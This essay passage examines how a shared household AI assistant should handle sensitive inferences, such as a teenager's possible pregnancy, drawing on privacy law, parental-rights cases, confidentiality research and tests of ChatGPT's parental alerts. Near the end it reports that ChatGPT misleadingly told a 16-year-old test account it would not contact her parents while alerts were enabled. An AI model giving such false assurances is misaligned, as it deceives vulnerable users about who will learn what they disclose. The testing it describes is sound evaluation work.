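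### Paying, registering, administering and being served

Someone who pays for a service can check what it costs, so the father is entitled to his grocery total, but paying does not seem to entitle him to news about his daughter's health. If payment determined access, a partner with no income would have no privacy from the one who earns, and no claim to learn anything in return. Some people also pay for an assistant they did not choose. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reports that all members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, now get Alexa+ at no extra charge, so a man who joined for the deliveries may now be paying for his family's assistant.

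Registering an account makes someone the company's customer, responsible for following its terms and protecting the password. Often it shows only who set up the assistant. It would be odd if a husband could receive findings about his wife, but she could receive none about him, because he entered his email address three years ago.

An administrator needs technical information, such as which devices are connected, whether one has failed and whether a stranger has logged in. The wife needs this to manage the calendars and settings, but she can do that job without knowing how her husband sounds in the evening. Similarly, an office worker who resets a colleague's password has no right to read that colleague's email.

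Being served by the assistant is different from paying for, registering or administering it, because the wife's plan for Thursday depends on whether her husband will be fit to drive. But her claim to know comes from the plan, and she would have it even if he had done all three himself. A neighbour whose child was getting a lift home in the same car would have nearly as good a claim, without owning any part of the assistant.

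### The account holder's best arguments

The father has stronger arguments than having paid for the assistant. If it orders the wrong things or unlocks the door for a stranger, he has to deal with the consequences. He is also the only person in the house who accepted the company's terms. Someone has to be told about a smoking pan or a person lying on the floor, and the assistant may lose time if it first works out who is entitled to know. Finally, he can argue that if he doesn't decide what the assistant tells him, the company will, without anyone there having met his daughter.

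These arguments establish a claim to information about the device and the house. A landlord owns the building, insures it and has to repair the boiler, so she needs to know about a leak, but she has no right to know that her tenant is pregnant. Controlling a device likewise gives no one authority over the people near it. When the father accepted the terms, he could agree to what the company does with his own voice and purchases, but he could not give up another adult's privacy. He may have a claim to know about the pregnancy as a parent, but that claim would be just as strong if his daughter had bought the speaker herself.

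The argument from safety also depends less on who owns the account than it seems to. If the mother in the memory case falls while her son is away on business, the assistant should alert someone who can reach her quickly. Her son is often the right person to tell because he lives in the house, whether or not the account is in his name.

The father's complaint about the company is harder to answer, because the company does choose the default. But sending every finding to the account holder would also be the company's choice, and it would interfere more in the family. If the assistant tells the daughter about her own body, she and her father can still decide between themselves what he learns.

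### What Google and Amazon show the account holder

According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, only adult "Admins" can use the written camera descriptions, the evening Home Brief and video history search. If an Admin searches for a person whose face is in the household's library, the results include every recorded event in which the camera detected that face.

This keeps children from searching for their parents, and it limits how many people can read the descriptions. For those who can't read them, it nearly reverses the inform-first rule. The daughter can appear in a summary that her father can open but she can't, so she can't correct it before he sees it. An adult who isn't an Admin is in the same position. If the mother's son is the only Admin, only he can read about her pacing the hall at night.

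With Alexa+, much depends on how the family arranges its accounts. Amazon ties each profile to the account it was created on, and *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains how to review and delete the recordings, transcripts and typed requests "associated with your Amazon account". Amazon doesn't say outright whether account holders can read what other people with profiles have asked. If account holders can, the son in the memory case could open the history and count his mother's questions himself.

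The inform-first rule covers only what the assistant says unprompted, so a company could follow it strictly and still leave the underlying records open to one member of the household. Deleting the history only partly solves this problem. Users can have Amazon delete it after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings at all. If they don't save recordings, the transcripts and typed requests still stay for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat. Amazon may also keep other records, including the products someone searched for. If the daughter asked the speaker about pregnancy tests and then deleted the question, a record of the search might remain.

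Separate accounts, one of the two arrangements Amazon offers families, would protect people better. Adults can share the benefits of Alexa+ without merging their accounts. However, when two adults link accounts, one adult's notifications can arrive on a device registered to the other until somebody changes the setting, so a private message to the husband about his drinking might appear on his wife's screen. All the adults also share their shopping lists. Amazon's advice on separate accounts covers only adults, so it does not help a 16-year-old with a profile under her father's account.

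In *Privacy threats in intimate relationships*, Levy and Schneier (2020) argue that designers wrongly treat a household as a single unit and often open everyone's data to whoever pays. Companies could build shared accounts differently. The paper compares two video services that offered several profiles on one account. Netflix had no privacy between profiles, while YouTube TV let each person protect their own with a password.

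### What families want

The most detailed study of what families want from a shared assistant is older than these products. For *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home* (2020), Luria, Zheng and colleagues visited 18 families in Pittsburgh, made up of 26 parents and 28 children and young people aged 12 to 21. In each home, a researcher read out illustrated stories about an imagined assistant, and the family discussed each one for a few minutes. The stories raised questions such as whether an assistant should keep a secret, or answer a parent who asks what a child has been doing. The researchers tried to make the assistant's behaviour neither obviously good nor obviously bad, so that people would argue about it.

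The families did not agree on whom the assistant should be loyal to. Some wanted it never to take sides, but most realised this would be difficult once it dealt with personal matters. One father thought it could not be accountable to both sides in a conflict and wanted it to be accountable to him. A child in another family thought a personal assistant should be loyal to its owner, but added, "If it's your family's, I don't know." A few participants said that an assistant in someone's bedroom should give priority to that person, which bases loyalty on whose space the assistant is in rather than on who bought it.

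Parents and children agreed much more about age. Both thought that parents should have access to some of their children's information, and that children should have less access to their parents'. Participants aged 12 to 14 overwhelmingly accepted this. Those aged 15 and over were more likely to want the same access as their parents, and parents expected the rules to change as their children grew up. The daughter in the pregnancy case is in the older group.

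Many parents said that looking would be invasive but admitted they would probably look. "I'm sorry, but I want to know," said one, who was also afraid of finding out. A teenager could not imagine their mother passing up a chance to read their web history. Other parents had fewer doubts, and one said a full report would be extremely valuable because children hide things that may turn out to be serious. Luria and colleagues suggest that limiting parents' access may be the best design, since parents would prefer not to be tempted. This is a good argument for a default that offers the father no report. He may badly want one on the evening he becomes suspicious, but on a calmer day still prefer to have to ask his daughter.

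Almost everyone agreed that the assistant should alert parents in an emergency, but they meant different things by "emergency". One parent wanted to hear only about threats to life, and another wanted to hear about "even an orange flag". A parent who wanted parenting advice only on request still wanted to know at once if a teenager was drinking beer. Some of these parents would surely count a pregnancy as an emergency, so their agreement on the exception doesn't settle what a designer should do about the daughter.

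The families also disliked the idea of an assistant that watched or listened to them, but were mostly comfortable with one that used their emails, texts, search histories and even medical records. A current model can infer things about a person by connecting such records. Luria and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people underestimate what some technologies can reveal, so participants might have been less comfortable if one of the stories had included a finding like the one about the daughter.

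The study's main weakness is that each family answered together. The children often contradicted their parents, but a girl who would hide a pregnancy from her father would find it hard to say so in front of him. The researchers also asked participants to set aside their worries about the companies behind the assistants. No parent was older than 58, and participants treated partners' roles as largely interchangeable, so the study is less useful for the memory and drinking cases.

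Luria and colleagues propose giving each person a separate agent, and several agents could share one speaker. The daughter would then know that her agent worked for her. But the father's agent could still read the shared grocery list and notice the missing pads, so it would need the same rule about findings.

### Residents who don't control the account

People who live with someone else's smart speaker often consider it partly theirs. Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed 19 people aged 20 to 34, mostly students, for *Owning and Sharing*. Ten lived with a smart speaker and nine had visited homes that had one. Those who regularly used a speaker at home regarded themselves as owners, even if they had no access to the account. The sample is small and young, but the finding suggests that a rule like "tell the owner" would confuse residents as well as designers.

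Account holders may be willing to accommodate the people they live with. In *I would have to evaluate their objections*, Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) surveyed 386 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. If a smart device made someone they lived with uncomfortable, 76% said they would turn it off or move it, 15% said they would not, and 9% said it would depend. Only 29% said they would do so for a neighbour. Those who said it would depend most often wanted to judge the objection first.

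That procedure fails when objecting would reveal the secret. The daughter would have to explain to her father why he shouldn't see her sleep records. In a focus group that Cobb and colleagues held before the survey, one participant worried that merely voicing a privacy concern makes a person look suspicious. Only six survey respondents described dealing with a device by talking to somebody about it, though the question was optional. The respondents who liked smart devices most were the least willing to accommodate others, and owners tended to like the devices more than non-owners did. An assistant that protects people only after they complain to the account holder will therefore miss many who need protection.

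### When the account holder is the danger

For some people, the most dangerous person who could receive a finding lives in the same house. Levy and Schneier cite a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. The analyses covered 29 types of attacker but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers. Yet in a 2014 NPR survey of American domestic violence shelters, 85% of shelters had helped survivors whose abusers stalked them by GPS, and 75% had helped survivors whose abusers eavesdropped on them with remote tools.

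An abuser who monitors his partner rarely needs technical skill. He may know her passwords, pay for the family's phone plan or have set up the cameras himself. At present he has to go through the records and work out what they mean, but an assistant that reported findings to the account holder would do this for him. Suppose that, over a month, a wife asks about rents in another town, looks up how to move the children to a new school and orders a second phone charger. The assistant might infer that she is planning to leave. If her husband registered the account, then under a rule based on ownership the assistant would tell him this, perhaps before she had told anyone.

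The assistant can't reliably tell which account holders are kind, so it can't solve this by reporting only to them. Levy and Schneier point out that one act can combine care and control. A man may check his wife's location both to know when to start cooking dinner and to make sure she hasn't been near a particular house. If the assistant by default gives no account holder findings about other people, it can be safe without judging anyone's character. A kind husband loses little, since he can ask his wife how she is.

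Privacy also has to be the default because switching it on can be dangerous. If a victim suddenly removes an abuser's access without an innocent explanation, he may take it as proof that she is hiding something and become more violent. Levy and Schneier call this the "blank slate" problem, and because of it, people who help victims sometimes advise them not to cut off his access immediately. When Levy and Schneier were writing, an iPhone showed a notice in the message thread when someone stopped sharing their location. If every household's assistant keeps findings private from the start, nobody has to risk suspicion by changing a setting.

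They also recommend that systems keep a record people can check to see who has looked at their data. This would not stop the son from reading his mother's questions, but she could find out and ask him why. None of these measures works against someone who can demand an unlocked phone. Levy and Schneier accept that a remote system will probably not know when a user is logging in under threat. A private message to the wife about her plan to leave could therefore still reach her husband. The assistant should not volunteer what it has detected even to her, since she already knows her own plans.

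### People who never registered

European data protection rules give people rights over their data whether or not they hold the account. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the privacy regulators of EU member states. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) distinguish registered users, who bought the assistant or configured an account, from people who knowingly use someone else's assistant and people who set it off by accident. A company should inform all three groups how it uses their data, though the EDPB admits that this may be especially difficult in practice.

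The guidelines also limit what a company may do with unregistered people's data. For most purposes beyond answering a request, the company needs consent from a specific person, so it should use an unregistered person's data only to carry out that person's own requests. The EDPB says that assessing users' health from the data an assistant collects goes far beyond what they can reasonably expect. On a strict reading, an assistant that picks up a visitor's cough while reading out the weather should not make a finding about it, so there would be nothing to disclose to anyone. It is less clear how this applies to a daughter with a profile under her father's account. She linked her ring herself, and at 16 she is old enough, under the rule the EDPB cites, to consent to the use of her data without a parent.

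*New EU guidelines on voice assistants and data protection* (Terés and Agustinoy, 2021) explains that unregistered users must also be able to see, correct and erase their data. A husband whose wife holds the only account could therefore ask the company for his own data. The EDPB counts inferred data among the personal data that voice assistants process, so these rights should also cover an inference about his drinking, even if he never typed that information in.

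Keeping one household member's information from another creates a privacy problem of its own. To recognise the daughter's voice, an assistant may have to compare it with the voices of everyone nearby, including guests who haven't consented. The EDPB therefore prefers voice recognition that runs only when a user asks for it. However, its guidelines apply to companies and don't determine which relative, if any, should be told about a pregnancy.

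### What an advance agreement would contain

A household could settle these matters before the assistant detects anything, rather than rely on defaults, as the American bioethics commission recommended for unexpected medical findings. The company would first have to list the kinds of findings its assistant can make and how often they are wrong. Each member would then state their preferences privately, on their own device. One parent in the study by Luria and colleagues suggested a similar list, on which users could tick what they considered dangerous. But a single list for the whole household would let one person decide for everyone.

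The table lists the main terms. Levy and Schneier note that most people never change a default, so the defaults in the last column would apply in most homes.

| Term | What each member decides | If the member doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Which findings to hear about, such as memory, drinking or pregnancy | Only findings the member would probably want and could act on |
| Records | Which records the assistant may combine, such as sleep data and shopping | The assistant uses each record only for the purpose the member linked it for |
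| Delivery | On which device and at what times | On the member's own device, or not at all if there is no private one |
| Contact | Whom to alert if the member is in serious danger | Whoever can help fastest, and only in an emergency |
| Other members | Whether anyone else may receive a particular kind of finding | Nobody |

The contact should accept the role beforehand, as in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, and need not live in the house. The permission has to be more precise than the letters in the New Jersey wills case, which never expressly allowed the lawyers to share a confidence. For example, "My son may know if I miss my heart tablets twice in a week" is specific enough to use, while "My family may know about my health" could cover almost anything.

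Everyone in the house should know the general rules, but no one should be able to read another member's answers on the form. If the father could see that his daughter had asked to hear about pregnancy, he would learn something from that alone. The account holder should not be able to fill in the form for another adult or change it later. No one can use the agreement to block a warning that protects someone else. The husband can refuse messages about his own health, but he can't forbid a warning that would protect the children in his car.

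Levy and Schneier recommend that systems regularly check whether people's sharing preferences have changed, because couples separate and children grow up. A household could reasonably review an advance agreement once a year, and again when somebody moves in or out.

### Agreeing under family pressure

Elderly parents, like teenagers, can give in to family pressure, so their agreement may not be free. Levy and Schneier describe a study in which adult children viewed home sensors, cameras and location tracking more favourably than their elderly mothers did, but typically thought they could persuade their mothers to agree. If the 74-year-old mother allows her son to receive findings about her memory, no one can tell from the form whether she wanted this or gave in after he kept asking.

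A company could prevent household members from ever receiving findings about one another. This would protect people from pressure to give permission, but it would also stop a mother from letting her son receive findings about her when she wants him to. A man trying to drink less might likewise want his wife to know if he started ordering whisky again.

It would be better to allow such permissions but make them easy to withdraw. Before telling the wife about a finding, the assistant would privately remind the husband of what he had agreed to and ask whether he still wanted it. If he said no, she would not be told that he had refused. Withdrawal is easier to hide here than with location sharing, where a dot disappears from a map. Findings are rare, so when she hears nothing, she can't tell whether he withdrew permission or there was nothing to report. Someone who insisted on seeing his settings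 could still find out.

The drawback is that he may withdraw the permission on the very evening he gave it for. Some people would prefer a promise they can't take back, which could be sensible for a man who knows his own habits. But the assistant can't tell his promise from one an abusive partner extracted, and a binding permission would trap anyone who gave it under pressure. The company should therefore let adults who can make their own decisions withdraw permission, even though some useful permissions will fail as a result. A child's permission should also expire, because what the daughter accepted at 12 to get a speaker in her bedroom is poor evidence of what she would accept at 16.

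## Parental authority and a teenager's pregnancy

The father in the pregnancy case can also appeal to his authority as a parent. His daughter is 16, he is legally responsible for her, and if she has a baby it will probably live in his house.

Whether that authority entitles him to hear about the pregnancy from the assistant depends on why parents have authority. People usually give three reasons: it protects the child's welfare, parents need it to carry out their responsibilities, and a child is too immature to decide alone. All three nearly always favour telling the parents when the child is five, but they may not when she is 16.

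### The parents' side

Sue Axon, an English mother of five, took the parents' case to court. She had had an abortion twenty years earlier and still regretted it. Her younger daughters were 12 and 15 when she began the case, and the thought that either might have an abortion without her knowledge horrified her. According to the High Court's *R (Axon) v Secretary of State for Health* (2006), she could not understand how such secrecy could be good for a girl, whose mother would be unable to help her through the abortion or care for her afterwards.

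A parent can also help a girl reach a clinic sooner. The review *Abortion care pathways and service provision for adolescents in high-income countries* describes a five-year study in which clinics turned away 35% of 15- to 17-year-olds because their pregnancies were too advanced, compared with 24% of women aged 18 to 24 and 20% of those aged 25 to 34. The percentages depend on whom the researchers recruited and on each clinic's limit, but the difference suggests that teenagers tend to arrive later. The review also describes teenagers in Texas who had hoped to keep an abortion secret but had to ask their parents for help reaching a clinic after a 2013 law led some to close.

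Parents who talk openly about sex may make it easier for their daughters to get care. Hall, Moreau and Trussell analysed survey data from 2,326 American women aged 15 to 19 in *Associations Between Sexual and Reproductive Health Communication and Health Service Use*. According to SIECUS's *Parents and Sexual Health Care Services*, those whose parents had discussed a range of sexual health topics with them were more likely to use health services, while those whose parents had spoken only about abstinence were less likely to. These associations don't show that the conversations caused the difference. They are evidence for talking to a daughter before a pregnancy, which parents can do without an alert from a shared AI assistant.

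A teenager's pregnancy affects her parents too. If she has the baby, her father may have to support the baby financially and look after it while she finishes school. If she ends the pregnancy and falls ill at home that night, he will probably be the one who finds her, and he won't know what to tell the doctor.

### Whether authority includes a right to be told

The welfare argument for telling a father that his daughter may be pregnant is strong, because most fathers know their daughters better than a technology company does, and a father can't protect his daughter from something he doesn't know about. But the argument justifies telling him only if it would do her more good than harm, and the assistant can't predict that from a grocery list. If parents had a right to every fact that might help them protect a child, they would also have a right to read her diary and listen to her phone calls.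 Few people would accept that for a 16-year-old, even though some diaries contain things that a parent urgently needs to know.

A father's responsibilities give him a claim to the information he needs to carry them out. In the first weeks of his daughter's possible pregnancy, he may not need to do anything new. If she becomes seriously ill or decides to have the baby, he will have much more to arrange and a much stronger claim to know. By then she will probably have told him, or he will have seen for himself. His responsibilities therefore support his finding out at some point, but they don't require the assistant to tell him while he is checking the grocery bill.

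Immaturity matters most if the daughter can't understand what is happening to her or what she could do about it, because someone else would then have to act. A typical 16-year-old understands what a pregnancy is and can ask a doctor about the rest. She might still be too frightened to do anything for weeks, which is a good reason to offer her help early and may also be a reason to involve an adult, though not necessarily her father.

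A father may end up paying for his teenage daughter's child, but that doesn't entitle him to hear about the pregnancy first. The father of a pregnant 25-year-old may also end up paying for a grandchild, and few people think her doctor should call him.

### Gillick and the Fraser guidelines

The English courts have worked through most of these arguments. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick wrote to her local health authority forbidding its staff to give her daughters any contraceptive or abortion advice without her permission. When it refused, she sued. She lost at first, won on appeal, and lost again in the House of Lords by three votes to two (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985).

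Lord Fraser, one of the majority, held that parental rights to control a child exist for the child's benefit, not the parent's, and are justified only as far as parents need them to carry out their duties. He agreed with an earlier judge, Lord Denning, who had called a parent's authority a "dwindling right" that begins with control and ends "with little more than advice". Fraser thought most wise parents already relaxed their control gradually as a child grew up.

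He accepted that parents are nearly always the best judges of a child's welfare, and that doctors should seldom act without them. But Gillick needed an absolute right to be informed and to refuse, and he would not grant her one. Under what doctors now call the Fraser guidelines, a doctor may give a girl under 16 contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' knowledge if:

1. she understands the advice;
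2. the doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents or to let the doctor tell them;
3. she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment;
5. her best interests require the doctor to provide it without her parents' consent.

People often confuse the Fraser guidelines with "Gillick competence", according to CQC, which regulates health care in England. Gillick competence is a child's capacity to consent to medical treatment in general, while the Fraser guidelines cover only contraception and sexual health.

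Axon's case, twenty years later, was about information rather than consent. Her lawyer argued that doctors should keep a young person's sexual health confidential from her parents only if telling them might harm her physical or mental health. Failing that, he asked for the same rule for abortion alone, which is invasive and irreversible and raises hard moral questions. Mr Justice Silber thought the narrower claim was stronger, but he rejected both. He held that once a child is mature enough to make the decision, her parents have a right to be told about her treatment only if she wants them to be.

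One of his reasons was that, under Axon's rule, a girl would not know whether she fell within the exception when she started talking to a doctor, so she might break off the consultation or never go. A company might be tempted to adopt a similar rule for a household assistant, under which the assistant would tell a father about his daughter's pregnancy unless it had reason to think he would react badly. The daughter could not predict what the assistant would conclude about him, so she would have to assume that it might tell him.

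The daughter in the kitchen is in a stronger position than the girls in either case. In England and Wales, a 1969 statute lets anyone aged 16 or over consent to medical treatment as an adult would, so a doctor would normally not have to assess whether she was mature enough to consent.

But these decisions don't bind a shared assistant. They concern doctors, who have a long-established duty of confidentiality and are treating a girl who came to them for help. A doctor can also find out how much she understands by talking to her. Cave's *Adolescent Consent and Confidentiality in the UK* distinguishes competence to consent to treatment from competence to decide who should know about it. A girl might understand a medical procedure but not how hard it would be to go through it without her family. Another might know what her father would do if he found out, yet be confused about her medical options.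 The assistant can't assess either kind of competence from a girl's shopping.

The order in which doctors should proceed does carry over to the assistant. They first encourage the girl to tell her parents. If she won't, under the guidance that Silber upheld, they make every effort to help her find another adult. The assistant could offer the same help, but it should not press her as a doctor might, because a doctor's patient knows she is pregnant or is asking for contraception, while the assistant is only guessing.

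### American law by state

In the United States, the answer depends on where the family lives. Silber described the American position and explained why he would not follow it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court confirmed that states could require a minor to notify a parent or get a parent's consent before an abortion, as long as she could ask a judge for permission instead, a procedure known as judicial bypass. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) overruled *Casey* and left states free to ban most abortions. A pregnant 16-year-old may therefore be able to arrange an abortion by herself in one state, need a parent or a judge in another, and have no legal way to get one in a third.

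States have generally given minors more freedom over other care. Most let them consent to treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and many let them consent to care during pregnancy. But some states have restricted this freedom. In 2024 Idaho passed a law that requires a parent's consent for most medical care of a minor and gives parents access to the minor's health records.

HIPAA, the federal privacy rules for medical records, largely defers to state law on what parents may see. If a minor has lawfully consented to her own care and the state forbids her doctor to tell her parents, the doctor needs her permission to tell them. If the state allows disclosure without requiring it, or has no rule, the doctor can decide whether to tell them. HIPAA applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and firms that handle records for them. It doesn't normally cover a shopping list or a sleep record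 that a family has given to a technology company. The daughter's doctor may therefore have to keep her pregnancy confidential even if the maker of her father's speaker does not.

A written finding can also become evidence. In 2022, Nebraska police investigating the end of a 17-year-old's pregnancy used a search warrant to obtain her Facebook messages with her mother about abortion pills. Both later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and a judge sentenced the mother to two years in prison. The mother had known about the pregnancy and helped her daughter, so telling a father about his daughter's pregnancy may put both of them in legal danger.

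If the assistant keeps a note that the daughter is probably pregnant, police or a lawyer in a family dispute might later obtain it. The assistant should tell her its conclusion and then delete it, keeping only what it needs to avoid sending the same message again. The drawback is that nobody could later check in detail whether it had handled her case properly. The grocery orders would also remain, and someone else could draw the same conclusion from them.

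State law also affects the help the assistant can offer. In most places it can safely suggest that she talk to an aunt. But in 2023 Idaho made it a crime for an adult to help a minor get an abortion by harbouring or transporting her within the state with the intent to hide it from her parents. An aunt who drove her niece to an appointment might be breaking that law without knowing it. Because such laws change and courts block parts of them, the assistant should check her state's current rules and direct her to a legal helpline before she involves anyone else in an abortion.

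### What teenagers do when they expect confidentiality

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three audiotapes of a visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with conditions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

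Either promise made students more open. Among those who heard one, 46.5% were willing to discuss sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. The share willing to see the doctor again was 53% with no promise, 62% with the conditional promise and 72% with the unconditional one. The conditional promise was therefore less effective than the unconditional one but better than none, which is encouraging for an assistant, since it can't honestly promise to keep quiet in every emergency. But the students were only imagining a visit, and more than half of those promised confidentiality were still unwilling to discuss sensitive subjects.

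Removing confidentiality seems to have a larger effect. In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin and asked what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Eleven percent said they would delay or give up those tests or treatment, although the survey made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. They apparently did not trust the limits of the rule, or did not want to risk a visit.

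A later national survey seems more reassuring. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, surveyed 1,526 girls under 18 at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. Most said they would keep using the clinic or would use nonprescription contraceptives, according to MDedge, and only about 1% said their only reaction would be to stop having sex. The two surveys are compatible, because Reddy and colleagues also counted girls who would only delay a test or give up a single service. About 60% of the girls in the national survey said their parents already knew they used a clinic, so a notice would mainly have affected the other 40%, some of whom presumably had good reasons for not telling their parents.

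Both surveys asked girls to predict their own behaviour, which people often do badly. England provides evidence of what teenagers did. For ten months, between the Court of Appeal's decision for Gillick in December 1984 and the House of Lords' reversal, doctors generally could not give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without a parent's consent. According to the evidence in Axon's case, the number of girls under 16 who sought such advice fell by just under a third, from 1.7 to 1.2 per thousand residents, and did not recover until at least 1988. There was no comparison group, and some girls may have stayed away because they needed consent rather than because they feared exposure. Silber also acknowledged that the government had no statistics proving that a loss of confidentiality would increase infections. But the slow recovery suggests that teenagers keep distrusting a service for years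 after it restores their privacy, which a company should consider before it experiments with alerts.

More recent evidence is consistent with this, though much of it is weaker. Among sexually experienced 15- to 17-year-olds in the American survey *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services*, 71.1% of those who had spent time alone with a health care provider in the past year had been asked about their sexual risks, compared with 36.6% of those who had not. This may be because doctors were more likely to see sexually active patients alone. A school nurse interviewed for *Barriers to sexual and reproductive care* had seen many students go without care because they did not want to ask their parents for permission.

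In research that the British government submitted in Axon's case, young people from Bangladeshi, Indian and Jamaican backgrounds feared that a family doctor might reveal something to relatives registered at the same practice. The concern was strongest among those of Indian origin. A shared assistant also serves the whole family, but it operates inside the home, and no professional body could discipline it for breaching confidentiality.

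### Alerts that parents already receive

In 2021, Apple dropped a plan to notify parents when a child under 13 opened a nude image. The child would first have seen a warning that her parents would be told, so she could have avoided the alert by leaving the image closed. The daughter in the kitchen would not have that choice, because the records behind an alert about her pregnancy would already exist by the time she learned of the alert.

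Under Britain's children's code, the national privacy regulator's standards for online services that children are likely to use, a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity or location should show the child an obvious sign while they do so. A company that offered fathers a pregnancy alert would therefore have to make sure their daughters knew about it. Girls who suspected they were pregnant could then avoid the alert by paying cash for what they needed. It would mostly catch girls who did not suspect they were pregnant, and their fathers would find out before they did.

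ChatGPT has the largest working system of parental alerts. OpenAI announced in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that parents and teenagers could link their accounts. When its systems detected signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, trained staff would review the case and contact the parent if they saw acute distress. OpenAI accepted that there would be false alarms, but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. In July 2026 it added alerts for teenagers whose accounts it had closed over violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. It added alerts about disordered eating in September.

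OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* does not list pregnancy among the reasons for alerting parents. The alerts describe the concern briefly and contain none of the conversation. Parents can stop a teenager from connecting health data to ChatGPT, but they can't see the data or read conversations about it. If the daughter linked her ring to a ChatGPT account under these controls, her father could disconnect the ring but could not learn from OpenAI how she had slept.

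The reasons for alerting a parent about self-harm or an eating disorder don't apply equally to a pregnancy. A teenager in a suicidal crisis may die that night. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, supports the eating-disorder alerts because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers relies on parents to help restore their weight, though she acknowledges that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the illness. A possible pregnancy is rarely an emergency on the day the assistant detects it, and a girl can see a doctor about it without her father.

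It is also unclear how reliably the alerts work. In November 2025, the children's media organisation Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm from test accounts. The alerts took at least a day, and sometimes more than two days, to arrive, if they came at all. By August 2026, OpenAI was aiming to notify parents within an hour.

In a later, larger test for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each one to a parent's account. The teenagers were suicidal, injuring themselves or suffering from an eating disorder, and said so explicitly within the first few messages. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

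Accounts that the testers used for weeks did produce a few alerts. Before OpenAI launched its version for teenagers in August, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for crisis resources, and received two alerts, both within an hour of testing the relevant topics. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation that prompted it, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

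Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before it can send alerts, and it has since added this delay to its help page. The testers stood by their conclusion because some of their new accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay can't explain the lack of alerts from those accounts. But Common Sense Media doesn't say how many there were, and four alerts from two accounts are too few to show what triggers an alert. The new accounts were also free, while at least some of the alerts came from paid accounts. Whatever the cause, a parent who links an account during a crisis can't count on hearing from OpenAI that evening.

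Amara, one of the invented teenagers, is 14 and lives with an abusive father; her mother is dead. She asks ChatGPT for a plan to end her life, and one of the test messages warns that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counts the missing alert as a failure, and a system that detects a suicidal child and does nothing has failed her. But if her father were the linked parent, a working alert would tell the man she fears that she is suicidal.

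Amara has no good alternative under OpenAI's design. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and the Trusted Contact feature, which lets users choose who is alerted, is for adults. If she unlinks the account, OpenAI tells her father. It would be safer to let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, and to have human reviewers contact that person or a crisis service when the conversation suggests that a parent is the danger. This would not protect a girl who had never mentioned her father's violence to the assistant.

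ChatGPT also misleadingly told a test account in the name of a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although parental alerts were on. This may have been literally true, since OpenAI's staff decide whether to send an alert, but a teenager would reasonably take it as a promise. A girl who later found out that her father had received an alert would probably never confide in an assistant again. The experiment by Ford and colleagues suggests that an honest conditional promise would have kept much of the benefit.

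Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that OpenAI should have tested the alerts on a smaller group first, to find out whether they flag the right conversations and whether they improve teenagers' lives. A pregnancy alert would need the same test, because it could correctly identify every pregnant girl and still leave many of them worse off.

### The daughter at 16, and at other ages

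Parental authority doesn't justify telling the father of the 16-year-old in the kitchen. She is old enough to consent to her own medical care in England and Wales, the finding is probably wrong, and if it is right she can ask for his help herself. The arguments for telling him should still influence what the assistant says to her. Time matters, so the message should come soon and mention that early advice gives her more options. Parents often help, so the assistant can ask whether she would like to work out how to tell him. In an American state where she needs a parent's consent for the care she wants, it should explain that to her, along with any alternative such as going to a judge. Even if the law requires her to involve her father, that alone doesn't justify the assistant telling him for her.

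If the daughter were 18, her father would have no parental authority to appeal to. Her pregnancy would affect him just as much as it does now, and she would understand it only slightly better. It would be strange for him to go overnight from having a full right to be told to having none, so a right that shrinks as she gets older makes more sense than one that ends all at once.

If she were 14, the case for involving a parent would be stronger. She would be more likely to panic or do nothing, and a doctor would have to decide whether she understood enough to consent to treatment. Younger teenagers in the study of Pittsburgh families also accepted their parents' access to information more readily than those aged 15 and over. But the assistant should still speak to her first, in simpler words, and try harder to help her find an adult she trusts. If her answers showed that she didn't understand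 what pregnancy meant, or that she was in danger, it would have a reason to involve someone else, perhaps her father if nothing suggested that he was part of the problem.

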